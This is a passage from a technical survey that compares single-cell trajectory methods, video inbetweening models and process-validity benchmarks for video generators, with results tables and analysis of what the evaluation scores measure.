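More curvature gave worse scores on every dataset. This is unsurprising because zero in principal components is normally the average cell, and there is no biological reason to expect cells to swing away from that average between measurements. The withheld-day test correctly rejected a poor assumption about the path between the endpoints.

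### Plain interpolation as a competitor

The last row of the first table is a baseline that von Bassewitz and colleagues added as "an intuitive bar to cross". It pairs cells by optimal transport and moves each one the right fraction of the way along a straight line, without a neural network or any training.

On Multiome, plain interpolation beats ten of the eleven other methods in the Cell-MNN paper's comparison, including Metric Flow Matching. Only Cell-MNN does better. On CITE-seq and the embryoid bodies, only Cell-MNN and Metric Flow Matching beat plain interpolation. This result is less secure, because Kapuśniak and colleagues report better scores for Wasserstein Lagrangian Flows than the comparison includes. With those scores, all three versions of Wasserstein Lagrangian Flows would beat plain interpolation narrowly on the embryoid bodies and more clearly on CITE-seq, but they remain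 well behind it on Multiome.

Von Bassewitz and colleagues point out that a method learning velocities from optimal-transport pairs is trained to reproduce plain interpolation. With a perfect network and perfect pairs, OT-CFM would match it exactly, so the two methods' scores differ because of imperfect training. In another experiment, they computed the pairs on each full dataset and trained OT-CFM on CITE-seq and Multiome together. Its Multiome score fell from 0.937 to 0.821, slightly better than plain interpolation.

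That drop of 0.116 is more than twice the gap between OT-CFM and Metric Flow Matching on the same dataset, so the details of training can matter more than the assumption under study. Other reruns support this. Du and colleagues' OT-CFM scores 0.952 on the embryoid bodies instead of 0.790. With 100 principal components on Multiome, the published scores are 54.8 for OT-CFM and 50.9 for Metric Flow Matching. Von Bassewitz and colleagues reran OT-CFM and got 51.4, which removes most of the difference.

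Cell-MNN doesn't learn from pairs, so it can do better than plain interpolation for reasons other than luck. Its network gives each cell a matrix A, and the cell's position z follows dz/dt = A z. Training compares the resulting population with later snapshots and penalises fast motion, which is a milder form of the assumption that cells change as little as possible. But its lead over OT-CFM disappears with ten principal components, where Cell-MNN's average score is 1.599 and OT-CFM's is 1.592. Von Bassewitz and colleagues did no further tuning for that comparison, so tuning might restore some of the lead.

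### How far apart the days are

Plain interpolation would also do well if the populations moved almost straight from one day to the next. For smooth motion, the error of a straight line at the halfway point grows with the square of the gap. On a circle of radius 1, the error is 0.29 if the two days are a quarter turn apart but only 0.03 if they are a twelfth of a turn apart. With close enough snapshots, nearly every reasonable assumption gives the same path between them, so a withheld day cannot distinguish these assumptions. Whether snapshots are close enough depends on how far and how sharply the population turns between them, so even snapshots several days apart can be close enough.

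Banerjee and colleagues provide evidence that the test works when the motion is strongly curved. Their model gives each simulated cell a smooth curve through the whole time course and penalises acceleration, so the population's velocity changes gradually. To avoid penalising motion like that of the rotating cloud, which the snapshots cannot reveal, they measure the acceleration of the population instead of that of single cells. They compare it with several others, including a method with no neural network that repeatedly averages snapshots by optimal transport. Their scores with each interior snapshot withheld in turn include:

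| Method | Simulated circle | Embryoid body, 2 dimensions | CITE-seq, 100 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated averaging | 1.961 | 0.428 | 31.06 |
| OT-CFM | 1.545 | 0.472 | 32.42 |
| Metric Flow Matching | 0.886 | 0.397 | 31.47 |
| Smooth curves, no penalty | 0.432 | 0.450 | 30.59 |
| Smooth curves with penalty | 0.427 | 0.350 | 30.55 |

On the circle, repeated averaging is more than four times as far from the truth as the smooth curves. On CITE-seq, its error is within 2% of theirs and lower than that of both OT-CFM and Metric Flow Matching. This suggests that the CITE-seq population moves fairly directly between the measured days, at least as far as this distance can detect. On the embryoid bodies, by contrast, penalising acceleration lowers the error by 22%.

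Banerjee and colleagues also withhold every second snapshot at once. This test is less severe than it sounds, because both neighbours of each missing day are still available. It mainly removes more distant days, which help in estimating how the motion changes direction. In this test on the embryoid bodies, repeated averaging comes first with 0.404, ahead of 0.412 for the smooth curves with the penalty. Withholding two or three days in a row would widen the gap and show more about the assumptions.

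### What a good score means

Even a perfect model would not score zero, because two random samples from the same population differ. In a five-dimensional Gaussian cloud with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, a cell from one sample of 3,300 is on average about 0.57 away from its nearest neighbour in another. Real cells are more clustered, so the minimum score for them is probably lower, but it could still make up much of a score of 0.7 or 0.8. Scoring one random half of the withheld cells against the other would give an estimate of this minimum. The score for returning the previous day's cells unchanged would be another useful reference.

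The datasets also have few withheld days, three for the embryoid bodies and two for each of the others, and the choice of day can matter more than the method. In *MIOFlow 2.0*, Sun, Rocha and colleagues (2026) tested a model with noise and growth on the embryoid bodies. Its errors on the three days were 0.807, 0.469 and 0.410, against 0.792, 0.474 and 0.461 for OT-CFM. The newer model's average error is only about 2% lower, while both models' errors are far larger on the first day than on the third. The paper is inconsistent about whether these errors are distances in two dimensions or fifty, so they should not be compared with other papers' scores.

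Rankings can also change with the coordinates. PACE penalises motion across the local direction of the data and uses the resulting path penalties to choose the pairs. Yu and colleagues tested it on one withheld day of the embryoid bodies, in a two-dimensional map made with PHATE, a nonlinear method. PACE scored 0.209, OT-CFM 0.278 and Metric Flow Matching 0.370, so bending the paths towards the data made the predictions worse here, although it had helped in five principal components. Those five components account for less than half of the variation in the embryoid-body data, so a good score there is weak evidence of accuracy for many of the genes.

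Yu and colleagues state that their scores measure the missing population and not the identities of the cells. In the example of the rotating cloud, a model in which every cell stands still would get the best possible score on every withheld day. Testing the paths of individual cells requires other measurements, such as RNA velocity, which compares newly made with processed RNA to estimate where a cell's gene activity is heading. PACE agreed with RNA velocity 15.4% better than competing methods, without having used it in training. This is useful evidence about direction, though Sun and colleagues warn that RNA velocity is sensitive to noise and reliable only over short times. Genetic barcodes, which cells pass on to their descendants, can show which early cells gave rise to which later ones. They give direct evidence about the coupling, but current methods record only a few noisy barcodes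 and do not show the route in between.

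## Between the first and last frame of a video

Unlike snapshots of cells, a video clip records the whole path between its first and last frames, so a video model can learn from millions of real paths. However, each pair of frames comes with only one path. A clip of a door opening shows only one of the things that could have happened between those two frames, so the model has to learn about the others from clips of other doors.

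### Giving the model two frames

Most models receive the two frames as a video with an empty middle. *Beyond Boundary Frames* (2025), a paper on talking heads, represents this video as [first frame, 0, …, 0, last frame] and pairs it with a mask that is 1 at both ends and 0 in between. An encoder compresses the video, and the model stacks the result and the mask onto the noisy clip as extra channels. At each position and time, the network has a noisy value, a given value and a flag for whether the given value comes from a real frame. Without the flag, an empty slot would look like a black frame. *MultiCOIN* (Tanveer, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar arrangement and trains with up to five extra frames in between, so a user can also set parts of the middle.

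Stacking puts the last frame only at the end of the clip, and attention carries its content to the middle. An attention layer compares each position with the "keys" of other positions and mixes in their "values", weighted by how well the keys match. *Beyond Boundary Frames* adds another attention layer along the time axis after every existing one. *StructInbet* (2025) computes keys and values from the two given frames and uses them in place of the generated frames' own, so the middle takes its appearance from both ends. The text prompt usually enters through attention too.

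Some models learn to use both frames during their main training. *Wan* (2025), the report on a family of open video models, describes joint training on four tasks: animating one image, continuing a video, connecting a first and a last frame, and filling in randomly chosen frames. In principle, this training teaches the model the right conditional distribution, in which videos that match both frames keep the relative odds they had under the prior.

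Other models start as image-to-video models, which have only learned to continue from a first frame. Developers can fine-tune them on pairs of frames or change only the sampling. *Sci-Fi* (2025), also known as EF-VI, argues that when both frames are fed in by the same mechanism, the last frame constrains the video less than the first because the model has had far less training with last frames. It proposes a separate, stronger mechanism for the last frame.

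### One pass from each end

Time-reversal sampling gets an image-to-video model to use a last frame without any further training. At each denoising step, the program does the following:

1. It gives the model the noisy clip and the first frame. The model predicts a clean clip that begins with this frame.
2. It reverses the order of the noisy frames and gives the model the result together with the last frame. The model predicts a clean clip that begins with the last frame.
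3. It reverses the second prediction, which now ends with the last frame.
4. It averages the two predictions and moves the noisy clip a little towards the average.

A method called TRF introduced this parallel version. ViBiDSampler, the sequential version, takes a step using the first frame, adds some noise back, then takes a step on the reversed clip using the last frame. Because it never averages the two predictions, it is less likely to produce clips unlike anything the model has learned.

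Both versions have the same flaw. In step 2, the model generates what might happen after the last frame, but the user needs what happened before it. Suppose a car faces right and is at 0 metres in the first frame and 10 metres in the last. In the first pass, the car drives from 0 to 10. In the second, it starts at 10 and, because cars mostly drive forwards, continues to 20. When the second pass is reversed, the car backs up from 20 to 10. Halfway through the clip, the car is at 5 metres in one prediction and 15 in the other, so averaging the pictures produces two faint cars.

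The sampler might instead settle on one car at an average position. If t runs from 0 to 1 and the weight shifts steadily from the first pass to the second, that position is

(1 − t) · 10t + t · (20 − 10t) = 30t − 20t²

The car reaches 10 metres halfway through, overshoots to 11.25 metres, then backs up to its final position. *Generative Keyframing* (Wang, 2025) describes this pattern in TRF's clips, including a red truck that rolls backwards and a dog whose legs move the wrong way. *Motion Prior Distillation in Time Reversal Sampling for Generative Inbetweening* (Jeon, Shin and colleagues, 2026) shows a child who should walk forwards but walks backwards or partly vanishes near the end.

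Two-way shooting, the method for sampling molecular paths, can simulate backwards from any point because molecular motion in equilibrium has the same statistics in both directions. Everyday video lacks this symmetry, since dogs seldom walk backwards and spilled milk never returns to the glass. Even for a swaying branch, which looks much the same in reverse, the forward and backward passes could produce different movements.

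### Making the two passes agree

Wang's method, Generative Inbetweening (GI), uses a second copy of the model for the backward pass. At each position in the picture, the temporal attention layers compute a table of how strongly frame j draws on frame k. GI takes these tables from the forward pass, rotates them by 180 degrees so that they describe the same motion in reverse, and imposes them on the second copy. Fine-tuning changes less than 2% of this copy's weights, using 100 clips generated by the original model, Stable Video Diffusion.

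Wang tested the method on 117 pairs of frames from DAVIS, a set of videos that mostly show people and animals, and 106 from the stock-video site Pexels. Its Fréchet video distance (FVD) was 425 on DAVIS and 307 on Pexels, while TRF scored 563 on both. DynamiCrafter, a model trained specifically for two frames, scored 440 and 393 at a lower resolution. A version of GI that learned backward motion without the rotated tables scored 550 and 459. The second pass therefore seems to need the particular motion of the first pass, not just a general ability to run backwards.

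Motion Prior Distillation, the method of Jeon and colleagues, removes the second prediction during the early denoising steps. It computes the change from each frame to the next in the clip predicted from the first frame. Then it starts at the given last frame and undoes these changes one by one, back to the beginning. This produces a second clip with the same motion as the first, but ending at the given last frame. The sampler blends the two clips and then takes the denoising step.

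If the program undoes each change at the frame where it occurred, the sums cancel. Let x̂(n) be the predicted frame n, N the number of frames and z the given last frame. The second clip is then

x̂(n) + z − x̂(N)

so every frame receives the same correction, namely the error at the end. This keeps the motion intact but also puts an imprint of the error on frames near the start, which later steps have to clean up. That might be why the method works only early on. Jeon and colleagues apply it for the first 20% to 30% of the steps, when the sampler settles the broad layout, and then return to ordinary time-reversal sampling. Extending it from 20% to all the steps roughly doubled the FVD on DAVIS, from 527 to 1,087.

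The evaluation used 100 pairs of frames from DAVIS and 45 from Pexels. In addition, 30 people were asked to mark clips with visible artefacts or unrealistic motion in 28 sets of videos. FILM, in the first row, is an older method that estimates how each part of the picture moves and shifts it accordingly. FCVG matches lines between the two pictures and uses them to guide every frame.

| Method | FVD, DAVIS | FVD, Pexels | Artefacts | Unrealistic motion |
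|---|---|---|---|---|
| FILM | 1,058 | 762 | 63% | 55% |
| GI | 655 | 477 | 22% | 14% |
| FCVG | 622 | 525 | 20% | 19% |
| TRF | 674 | 796 | 28% | 25% |
| TRF with Motion Prior Distillation | 612 | 461 | 20% | 23% |
| ViBiDSampler | 559 | 641 | 28% | 25% |
| ViBiDSampler with Motion Prior Distillation | 527 | 413 | 9% | 10% |

The method lowers the FVD of both samplers on both datasets, much more on Pexels than on DAVIS. Viewers also preferred it, although it reduces unrealistic motion only slightly for TRF. The viewers' figures for plain TRF and plain ViBiDSampler are the same to within rounding in both columns, so one pair may be a copying error.

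*Destination-Conditioned Adaptation with Semantic-Geometric Alignment for Generative Inbetweening*, a later paper, reports less favourable results for Motion Prior Distillation. On FCVG's test set, the method's FVD was 449, better than GI's 498 but worse than FCVG's 392. The order was the same on TGI-Bench, which includes larger motions, although Motion Prior Distillation had the best score for motion alone. Different settings may have contributed to the less favourable results, since the same paper's timing test ran the method with 49 frames and 50 steps, while Jeon and colleagues used 25 frames and 25 steps.

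### Training with the destination

The model in that paper, DSG-GI, starts from a version of Wan that already accepts two frames. It adds features of the last frame at every moment of the clip, with a weight that rises steadily from 0 at the start to 1 at the end. EF-VI instead puts most of the weight on the final moment.

Stronger guidance towards the end did not by itself improve the frames in between. Plain fine-tuning on 20,000 stock clips gave an FVD of 335 on FCVG's test set. Adding the guidance improved the FVD to 328 but worsened the three other scores, including the one for motion. DSG-GI therefore adds two training penalties. One compares the relations between parts of the clip in the model's representation with those in a video-recognition network's representation of the real clip. The other follows each part of the picture along its real motion and penalises changes in its content.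 With both penalties, the FVD was 331 and the other three scores were better than with fine-tuning alone. The choice of base model seems to matter most on this test set, because even plain fine-tuning of Wan gave a much lower FVD than Motion Prior Distillation, which uses the older Stable Video Diffusion and scored 449.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Video Diffusion Models Predict Past Frames?*, attack the bias towards forward motion directly. They train one model on every clip in both directions, with a learned token that indicates the direction. Both versions have to match the same real clip, so they should also match each other, which the paper calls cycle consistency. Generation needs only the forward version and takes no longer than before. They trained on 5,000 clips from the VidGen-1M collection and tested on 100 others and on UltraVideo, a collection the model had not seen.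 Their main base model was FramePack, which can take a last frame without special training. The FVDs were:

| Model | VidGen-1M, 37 frames | VidGen-1M, 73 frames | UltraVideo, 37 frames | UltraVideo, 73 frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FramePack | 1,049 | 686 | 878 | 565 |
| Trained on forward clips only | 932 | 706 | 617 | 440 |
| Trained in both directions | 885 | 601 | 477 | 321 |

In a separate test with 20 participants, viewers chose the new model's 73-frame clips as the best of three in 52.7% of trials.

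Liu and colleagues also swapped the two frames, generated the clip in reverse and compared it with the forward clip. On VidGen-1M with 37 frames, the average pixel difference fell from 14.1% to 10.8% of the full range. If several valid sequences can connect the same two frames, two correct samples will often differ, so a smaller difference could mean better motion or less variety. Comparing two forward clips generated from different noise would help distinguish these explanations.

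A model that streams its output has the further problem that it cannot revise the early part of a clip, because viewers have already seen it. *Taomate-F1* (Zhang, Gan and colleagues, 2026) trains such a model on the frames between the endpoints as well as the endpoints themselves. A teacher model generates a clip from the same frames, prompt and noise as the streaming model. The training shrinks each compressed frame of both clips to an 8 by 8 grid, then penalises differences between the two clips' grids and in how those grids change over time. The streaming model also receives the arrival time of the last frame, because how fast it should move towards that frame depends on the time left, just as the drift of a Brownian bridge depends on T − t.

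On 168 pairs of frames, the last frame of the ten-second clips matched the requested picture with a peak signal-to-noise ratio of 31.1 decibels. This fell to 28.5 without the teacher's intermediate frames and to 26.9 without the arrival time. Supervising the intermediate frames therefore also helped the model reach the requested last frame. But the teacher's clip shows only one possible path between the two frames, and the student learns to favor the same kinds of paths as the teacher.

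### What the models favour

When two frames leave much open, the same kinds of interior keep turning up. Some of these tendencies have numbers behind them, while others rest on a few published examples:

| Tendency | Observation | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Common motion | With the frames swapped, a dog turns round and walks forwards instead of backing up (Liu and colleagues) | Illustrated |
| Little motion | GI, FCVG and some fine-tuned models produce fewer moving clips than real footage contains (Liu and colleagues) | Measured |
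| Jump to the last frame | A skateboarder takes up the final pose within a few frames, then stays still (Liu and colleagues) | Illustrated |
| Dissolves and morphs | A skier leaves ghost images (Jeon and colleagues), and a subject changes shape between frames (Liu and colleagues) | Illustrated, as the survey counts all artefacts together |
| Camera movement | A full view of a violinist becomes a close shot midway (Zhang and colleagues) | Illustrated |
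| Pull from the first frame | Stable Video Diffusion tends to produce only certain motions from a given picture (Wang) | Illustrated |

VBench's dynamic degree measures motion, roughly as the share of clips with clear movement. On VidGen-1M, real 37-frame clips scored 0.98, while GI and FCVG both scored 0.63. On UltraVideo, the real clips scored 0.86, GI 0.43 and FCVG 0.36. The shorter length of GI and FCVG clips, 25 frames, can't explain their lack of movement, because covering the same change in fewer frames takes more movement between frames. Other models do better. ViBiDSampler, for example, scored 0.96 on VidGen-1M and 0.75 on UltraVideo.

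Training can make the problem worse. On VidGen-1M, fine-tuning FramePack on forward clips alone lowered its dynamic degree from 0.83 to 0.59, while training in both directions raised it to 0.90. Liu and colleagues suggest that a model can easily satisfy much of the training objective by copying one of the given frames. On UltraVideo, however, forward-only training raised the score from 0.64 to 0.79, so whether the score falls depends on the data.

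It is still unclear how strongly the first frame outweighs the last. Zhang and colleagues measured how closely ten-second clips match the intended last frame. The typical pixel error is about 2% of the full range for MiniMax's H3, 6% for Wan and 19% for SkyReels. Without the same figures for the first frame, these errors show only that some models don't reproduce the last frame accurately.

### Prompt, length and distance

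A prompt can change what happens between the two frames. In examples from Tanveer and colleagues, the same two frames lead to different clips depending on the text, a drawn path or a depth setting. In one pair of clips, a cat passes either in front of a pumpkin or behind it. They measured the effect only for drawn paths. On DAVIS, the average distance between the requested and the generated path was 2.44, compared with 5.25 for an earlier model, Framer. They also warn that the given frames can override the motion controls. The dog that turned round is an example of the model's prior overriding the prompt, because Liu and colleagues had asked for a dog walking backwards. In many tests, the prompt adds no information beyond the two frames. For DSG-GI, a vision-language model wrote each caption from those frames alone, so the prompt was itself a guess about what happened between them.

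Liu and colleagues' 37-frame and 73-frame clips have the same endpoints, so they allow a fair test of the effect of length. On VidGen-1M, dynamic degree fell from 0.59 in the shorter clips to 0.36 in the longer ones for the model trained only in the forward direction, and from 0.90 to 0.87 for the model trained in both directions. It hardly changed for real clips, from 0.98 to 0.97. A weak model apparently generates little motion in the extra time.

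To make one-minute clips, Zhang and colleagues joined several short clips from each model that cannot stream. A still picture at a join fixes the pose but not the speed or direction of movement, so a slow gesture can suddenly accelerate or turn. Small colour errors also build up. The largest deviation from the first frame's colours rose from 0.011 in H3's ten-second clips to 0.055 in its one-minute clips. For the streaming model, it rose only from 0.006 to 0.008.

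There is less evidence on the effect of distance. Wang shows a failure on a motorway, where few cars appear in both frames and the two passes have little in common to join. The base model may also never generate, from either frame, the motion that connects them. This resembles a path with zero prior probability, which reweighting cannot recover. A proper test would vary the distance between the end frames while keeping the number of frames between them fixed.

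### Scoring against one real clip

Researchers usually take the two frames from a real video and compare the generated middle with the real one. Frame-by-frame scores such as LPIPS penalise a model for choosing a different but equally valid interior. Suppose people walk round a table on the left half the time and on the right half the time, at positions −1 and 1. A perfect sampler picks the wrong side in half the tests, with a squared error of 4, so its average squared error is 2. A model that always puts the person at 0, in the middle of the table, has a squared error of 1. In general, the expected squared error of a correct random sample is exactly twice that of always predicting the average. Sampling many interiors per pair and keeping the best score would be fairer to the sampler, but it wouldn't show how often the model produces a bad one.

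LPIPS results show a similar effect, although LPIPS is not a squared pixel error. *Destination-Conditioned Adaptation with Semantic-Geometric Alignment for Generative Inbetweening* reports a better LPIPS for FILM than for DSG-GI on TGI-Bench (0.229 against 0.241), but a worse FVD (568 against 292). In Wang's example of a running person seen in two similar poses, FILM slides the body across the picture along the shortest path and loses the motion of the legs.

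FVD compares whole sets of clips, so a walker who goes left instead of right doesn't worsen the score if the overall mix is correct. But FVD is noisy for the 45 to 117 clips in many of these tests, and its values can't be compared across tests. FILM scored 372 on Wang's selection of Pexels clips and 762 on Jeon and colleagues' selection.

Clips with little motion can do well on scores that involve no comparison with a real clip. On the 73-frame VidGen-1M clips, the model with forward training scored 0.989 for absence of flicker, higher than the real videos' 0.960, although barely a third of its clips had clear motion. Liu and colleagues therefore prefer scores close to those of real video over the highest possible ones. Human viewers can accept any plausible frames between the two given ones, and Jeon and colleagues showed their viewers only the given frames and the generated clips. Such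 judgements suit the problem better than a frame-by-frame comparison, but someone who watches a clip quickly can miss whether a task was carried out correctly.

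## Videos that reach the right end by a wrong route

Some tasks have rules that apply throughout a video, so a checker can judge the video without comparing it to a single real clip. A line drawn through a maze may take any open corridor but may not cross a wall. A chess piece has to make a legal move, a robot arm has to grip a cup before lifting it, and a resting ball cannot start rolling until something pushes it.

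Most tests of this kind give the model only the first frame and describe the goal in words, so they are indirect evidence about videos with two fixed frames. A model that also receives the last frame does not have to predict what the end looks like, but it still has to generate a valid route there.

### Outcome and process in VIPER

*VIPER* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2025) contains 309 items in 16 tasks, including mazes, sudoku, checkmate in one move, rolling dice, collisions and object manipulation. GPT-5, a vision-language model, judges frames sampled evenly from each clip. A clip scores only if at least one sampled frame shows the goal achieved (a correct outcome) and every sampled frame obeys the task's constraints (a valid process).

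In a pilot, Li and colleagues generated one clip for each of 50 tasks. Veo 3.1 succeeded in 66% of tasks and Sora 2 in 70% when judged by the last frame, but in only 30% and 24% when judged by the whole video. In one failed clip, an extra book appears along the way. Li and colleagues call reaching the right end by a wrong route "outcome-hacking", although there is no evidence in the data that the models are exploiting the score.

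They deliberately chose pilot tasks in which the process matters, so the full benchmark is a fairer guide. The last column here follows from the other two:

| Model | Correct outcome | Correct outcome and valid process | Share of correct outcomes with an invalid process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sora 2 | 47.0% | 23.3% | 50% |
| Veo 3.1 | 56.1% | 20.3% | 64% |
| Wan 2.6 | 42.6% | 18.6% | 56% |
| Seedance 1.5 Pro | 41.1% | 9.5% | 77% |
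| HunyuanVideo 1.5 | 27.5% | 8.1% | 71% |
| Wan 2.2 | 26.6% | 7.7% | 71% |

Sora 2 leads because of tasks in which the video shows someone's written solution to a problem on a whiteboard. It scored 58.3% on these, while no other model exceeded 13.3%. Its average over the other five groups of tasks is 16.3%, below 21.7% for Veo 3.1 and 22.3% for Wan 2.6.

The score also depends on how many frames per second the judge receives. With one frame every two seconds, Veo 3.1 scored 28.2% and Sora 2 scored 28.0%. With two frames per second, they scored 15.4% and 21.9%. At the standard rate of one frame per second, a violation that lasts a quarter of a second has a one in four chance of appearing in a sampled frame, so some clips that pass are probably invalid.

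With eight attempts per task, Sora 2 produced at least one valid clip for 58.6% of tasks and Veo 3.1 for 43.2%. If all tasks were equally hard, eight attempts would have solved 88% and 84% of them. The successes are therefore concentrated in some tasks, and on others the models rarely or never find a valid route. More attempts help little on those tasks. Eight attempts also give the judge eight chances to make a mistake. A judge that wrongly accepts 5% of invalid clips would accept at least one clip on about a third of impossible tasks.

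### Errors by the judge

With a detailed rubric for each task, GPT-5 generally agreed with human experts on more than 90% of VIPER's clips, compared with about 60% without the rubric. Even 90% agreement can leave a large error in the measured success rate when valid clips are rare. If GPT-5 misjudged about 10% of valid clips and 10% of invalid ones, Sora 2's measured success rate of 23.3% would correspond to a true rate of about 17%.

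The frame-rate experiment also suggests some noise. Veo 3.1's outcome score fell from 61.5% to 58.9% as the frame rate rose, even though adding frames should only make it easier to find one that shows the goal.

Other studies found similar problems with judge models. *Wan-R1* (2026) describes a maze video that a judge model gave a perfect score despite visible glitches. *VBVR-Pro* (2026) reports that judging the same videos again can change 55% to 93% of their scores, even at the setting meant to remove randomness. *Towards Reliable VLM Judges* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on pairs of simulated trajectories in which a small change alters the outcome. The judges were poor at telling the two apart, and their verdicts depended on how the evidence was presented.

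A program can check videos of puzzles and simple robot scenes. The verifiers in *ViDecide* (2026) read the state of the board or blocks from each frame, replay the moves and report the first move that breaks a rule. On 140 generated robot videos, the verifier agreed with human labels more than 95% of the time. Checking the moves matters because two frames can each look legal even when the move between them breaks a rule. For example, a single frame of a bishop on a new square wouldn't show that it got there by moving like a knight.

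Where no such program exists, denser sampling can help. In *VGI-Bench* (2026), the judge checks the video at four frames per second in short overlapping windows and picks out suspicious frames. The final score multiplies a score for completing the task by a score for following the rules, so a good ending cannot make up for a broken process.

### Newer models and chain reactions

Wu, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *WorldReasonBench*, tested eleven generators, some of them newer than VIPER's, on 436 cases. One model answers five to seven questions about each clip, and another compares the answers with the correct ones. The headline score is

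(overall accuracy)^0.8 × (accuracy on the order and causes of events)^0.2

so a clip loses points if it gets only the static content right. Seedance 2.0 came first with 39.8 out of 100, followed by Veo 3.1 Fast with 35.3 and Sora 2 with 34.3. No open model scored above 17.9.

The open models' accuracy on process, meaning the order and causes of events, was only 54% to 63% of their overall accuracy, compared with 71% to 91% for the closed models. Better generators therefore seem to have a smaller gap in accuracy between still content and process, though even they answer most questions wrongly.

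Collisions allow a more exact test because a simulator can supply the correct motion. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Future Is Not a Causal Future*, simulated 50 chain reactions, such as rows of falling dominoes, and gave nine open models the first frame and a description of each scene. They measured overlap as the area where both the generated and simulated videos show motion, divided by the area where either does. The average overlap was 0.194 when timing was ignored and 0.043 when the motion also had to occur at the right moment. The best model, Wan2.2-I2V-A14B, scored 0.312 and 0.080.

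This timed score is strict because a chain that starts slightly late can lose most of its points. But allowing the generated clip to be stretched and compressed in time raised the average only to 0.063, so timing explains only a small part of the mismatch.

In an audit of 90 clips, 84.4% of first failures were basic ones, in which the scene changed inconsistently or an expected event did not happen. A clip that loses a domino at the start counts as an early failure whatever happens afterwards, so the later stages aren't necessarily easy.

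### Why the route goes wrong

One possible explanation is that a correct end is easier to depict than a valid process, because it takes only one good frame rather than a whole sequence of them. If each of eight sampled frames independently had a 90% chance of being valid, only 43% of clips would pass. Some of the gap in VIPER therefore comes from its requirement that every sampled frame be valid.

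Luo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Evaluation to Enhancement*, found the opposite pattern when they scored rule-following and the last frame separately on a scale of 1 to 5. Veo 3.1 scored 3.95 for following the rules and 3.05 for the last frame, while Sora 2 scored 3.79 and 2.98. Several differences could explain this. On a five-point scale, a clip can still score well despite a brief slip that would fail it in VIPER. A clip in which little happens breaks few rules but doesn't reach the goal. VIPER counts the goal as reached if it appears in any sampled frame, whereas Luo and colleagues look for it in the last one. Models often keep changing the picture after completing a task, so a clip could reach the goal under VIPER's test but miss it under theirs.

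Models may also fail because a single frame rarely shows the rules. A picture of a chessboard, for example, doesn't show how a knight moves. But this probably isn't the main problem, because stating the rules in VIPER raised Veo 3.1's score only from 20.3% to 22.7%. The gain was larger for mazes and board puzzles, from 20.0% to 31.3%, but the score for planning tasks fell from 41.0% to 37.6%.

Describing what should happen helps more. In WorldReasonBench, explicit hints raised Sora 2's accuracy from 35.1% to 45.4%. For the simulated chain reactions, describing the full sequence of events raised the average score on questions about the events from 0.193 to 0.325, and the timed overlap from 0.043 to 0.067. Luo and colleagues trained a separate model to work out the solution and write it into the prompt. These prompts raised Wan 2.2's score from 26.7% to 44.5% on V-ReasonBench, whose tasks can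 be checked from the last frame. Missing information about what should happen therefore accounts for part of the problem, but models often fail to carry out a sequence even when the prompt spells it out.

The training objective may also contribute. A line that crosses a maze wall at a spot of 10 by 4 pixels affects only about 0.004% of a frame of 1280 by 720 pixels. A perfect model would still avoid the crossing, because the training penalty is lowest when every detail is right, but an imperfect model can reduce the penalty more by improving textures and lighting than by fixing the crossing. *K2V* (O'Mahony, Olmeda Reino and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that visual quality and physical understanding are largely uncorrelated across current generators, which fits this explanation but doesn't establish it. Training the same model with and without an extra penalty for broken rules would be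 a better test.

O'Mahony and colleagues suggest another cause. In a row of dominoes, each fall depends on the one before, so working out the result takes a long chain of steps. A model that denoises all frames together has a fixed number of layers, which limits how long a chain it can compute, and they cite a theoretical result that extra denoising steps don't remove this limit.

### Planning the frames in between

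One remedy is to have another model determine the intermediate states first. In K2V, a language model plans the next five seconds, and an image editor creates each keyframe by changing the previous one. The language model checks each keyframe before accepting it, and Wan 2.2 then generates the frames between keyframes.

*Physically Plausible Video Generation via Visual-Semantic Chain-of-Events Conditioning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) breaks the process into up to five events, uses physics formulas to estimate quantities such as speeds and angles, and draws a keyframe at the end of each event. *PSC-Gen* (Shin, Jang and colleagues, 2026) also checks its keyframes, then uses a fast video model to connect them into a rough clip. A blurred version of this clip guides the main model during only the first four denoising steps, which sets the overall motion without copying the clip's visual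 defects.

All of these methods improved the 14-billion-parameter version of Wan 2.2:

| Method | PhyGenBench, before and after | Physics-IQ, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| O'Mahony and colleagues | 52.7 → 63.3 | 32.2 → 55.0 (Verified version) |
| Wang and colleagues | 54.0 → 72.1 | 38.3 → 44.9 |
| Shin and colleagues | 57.7 → 68.8 | 39.0 → 41.0 |

PhyGenBench uses judge models to check whether a video shows the right physical phenomenon, while Physics-IQ compares the video's motion with real recordings. The judges and test versions differ between rows, so the table is more useful for comparing each method's before and after scores than for ranking the methods. The last two methods improve much less on Physics-IQ than on PhyGenBench. In robot videos, Shin and colleagues' method scored 77.8 for following instructions but only 14.6 for physical plausibility.

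K2V's large gain on Physics-IQ Verified may come partly from keeping still scenes still. It repeats keyframes where nothing should move and freezes the picture once everything in the plan has come to rest. Without these measures, its score on the central camera view falls from 56.0 to 51.9. Pixel comparisons can overvalue stillness. On a Physics-IQ clip of a burning candle, Wan 2.2's motionless flame scored 99.95 and Shin and colleagues' flickering one scored 6.11, so they left the three candle clips out of their results. A stronger generator can also achieve much of the gain without K2V's keyframes, as FLUX 3 scored 51.1 on the Verified test.

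K2V also provides the most direct evidence about fixing only two frames. When O'Mahony and colleagues kept only the first and last keyframes, the score on the central view fell from 56.0 to 48.6, which supports Wang and colleagues' argument that two endpoint frames leave too much of the process unspecified. Still, 48.6 is well above the 32.2 that plain Wan 2.2 scored over all camera views, so a planned last frame and a more detailed caption seem to help a good deal even without keyframes in the middle.

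Tests with real keyframes show how much a model could gain from better planning. Given evenly spaced frames from the real video, the smaller version of Wan 2.2 improved from 27.7 with one frame to 67.4 with six. But correct keyframes don't guarantee correct motion between them. O'Mahony and colleagues report balls that curve between keyframes when they should roll straight. When two identical keyframes are far apart in time, the model often adds motion even though nothing should move.

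## How guidance changes the interior

Keyframes shape the middle of a path by fixing more of it in advance. Guidance leaves the middle open and raises the odds of interiors that score well, whether the score comes from a text prompt, a physics checker or a model of human preferences. Let r be the reward for a complete path and λ the strength of the guidance. With the endpoints held fixed, the ideal result is the prior multiplied by an exponential of the reward:

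p*(path | endpoints) ∝ p(path | endpoints) exp(λ r(path))

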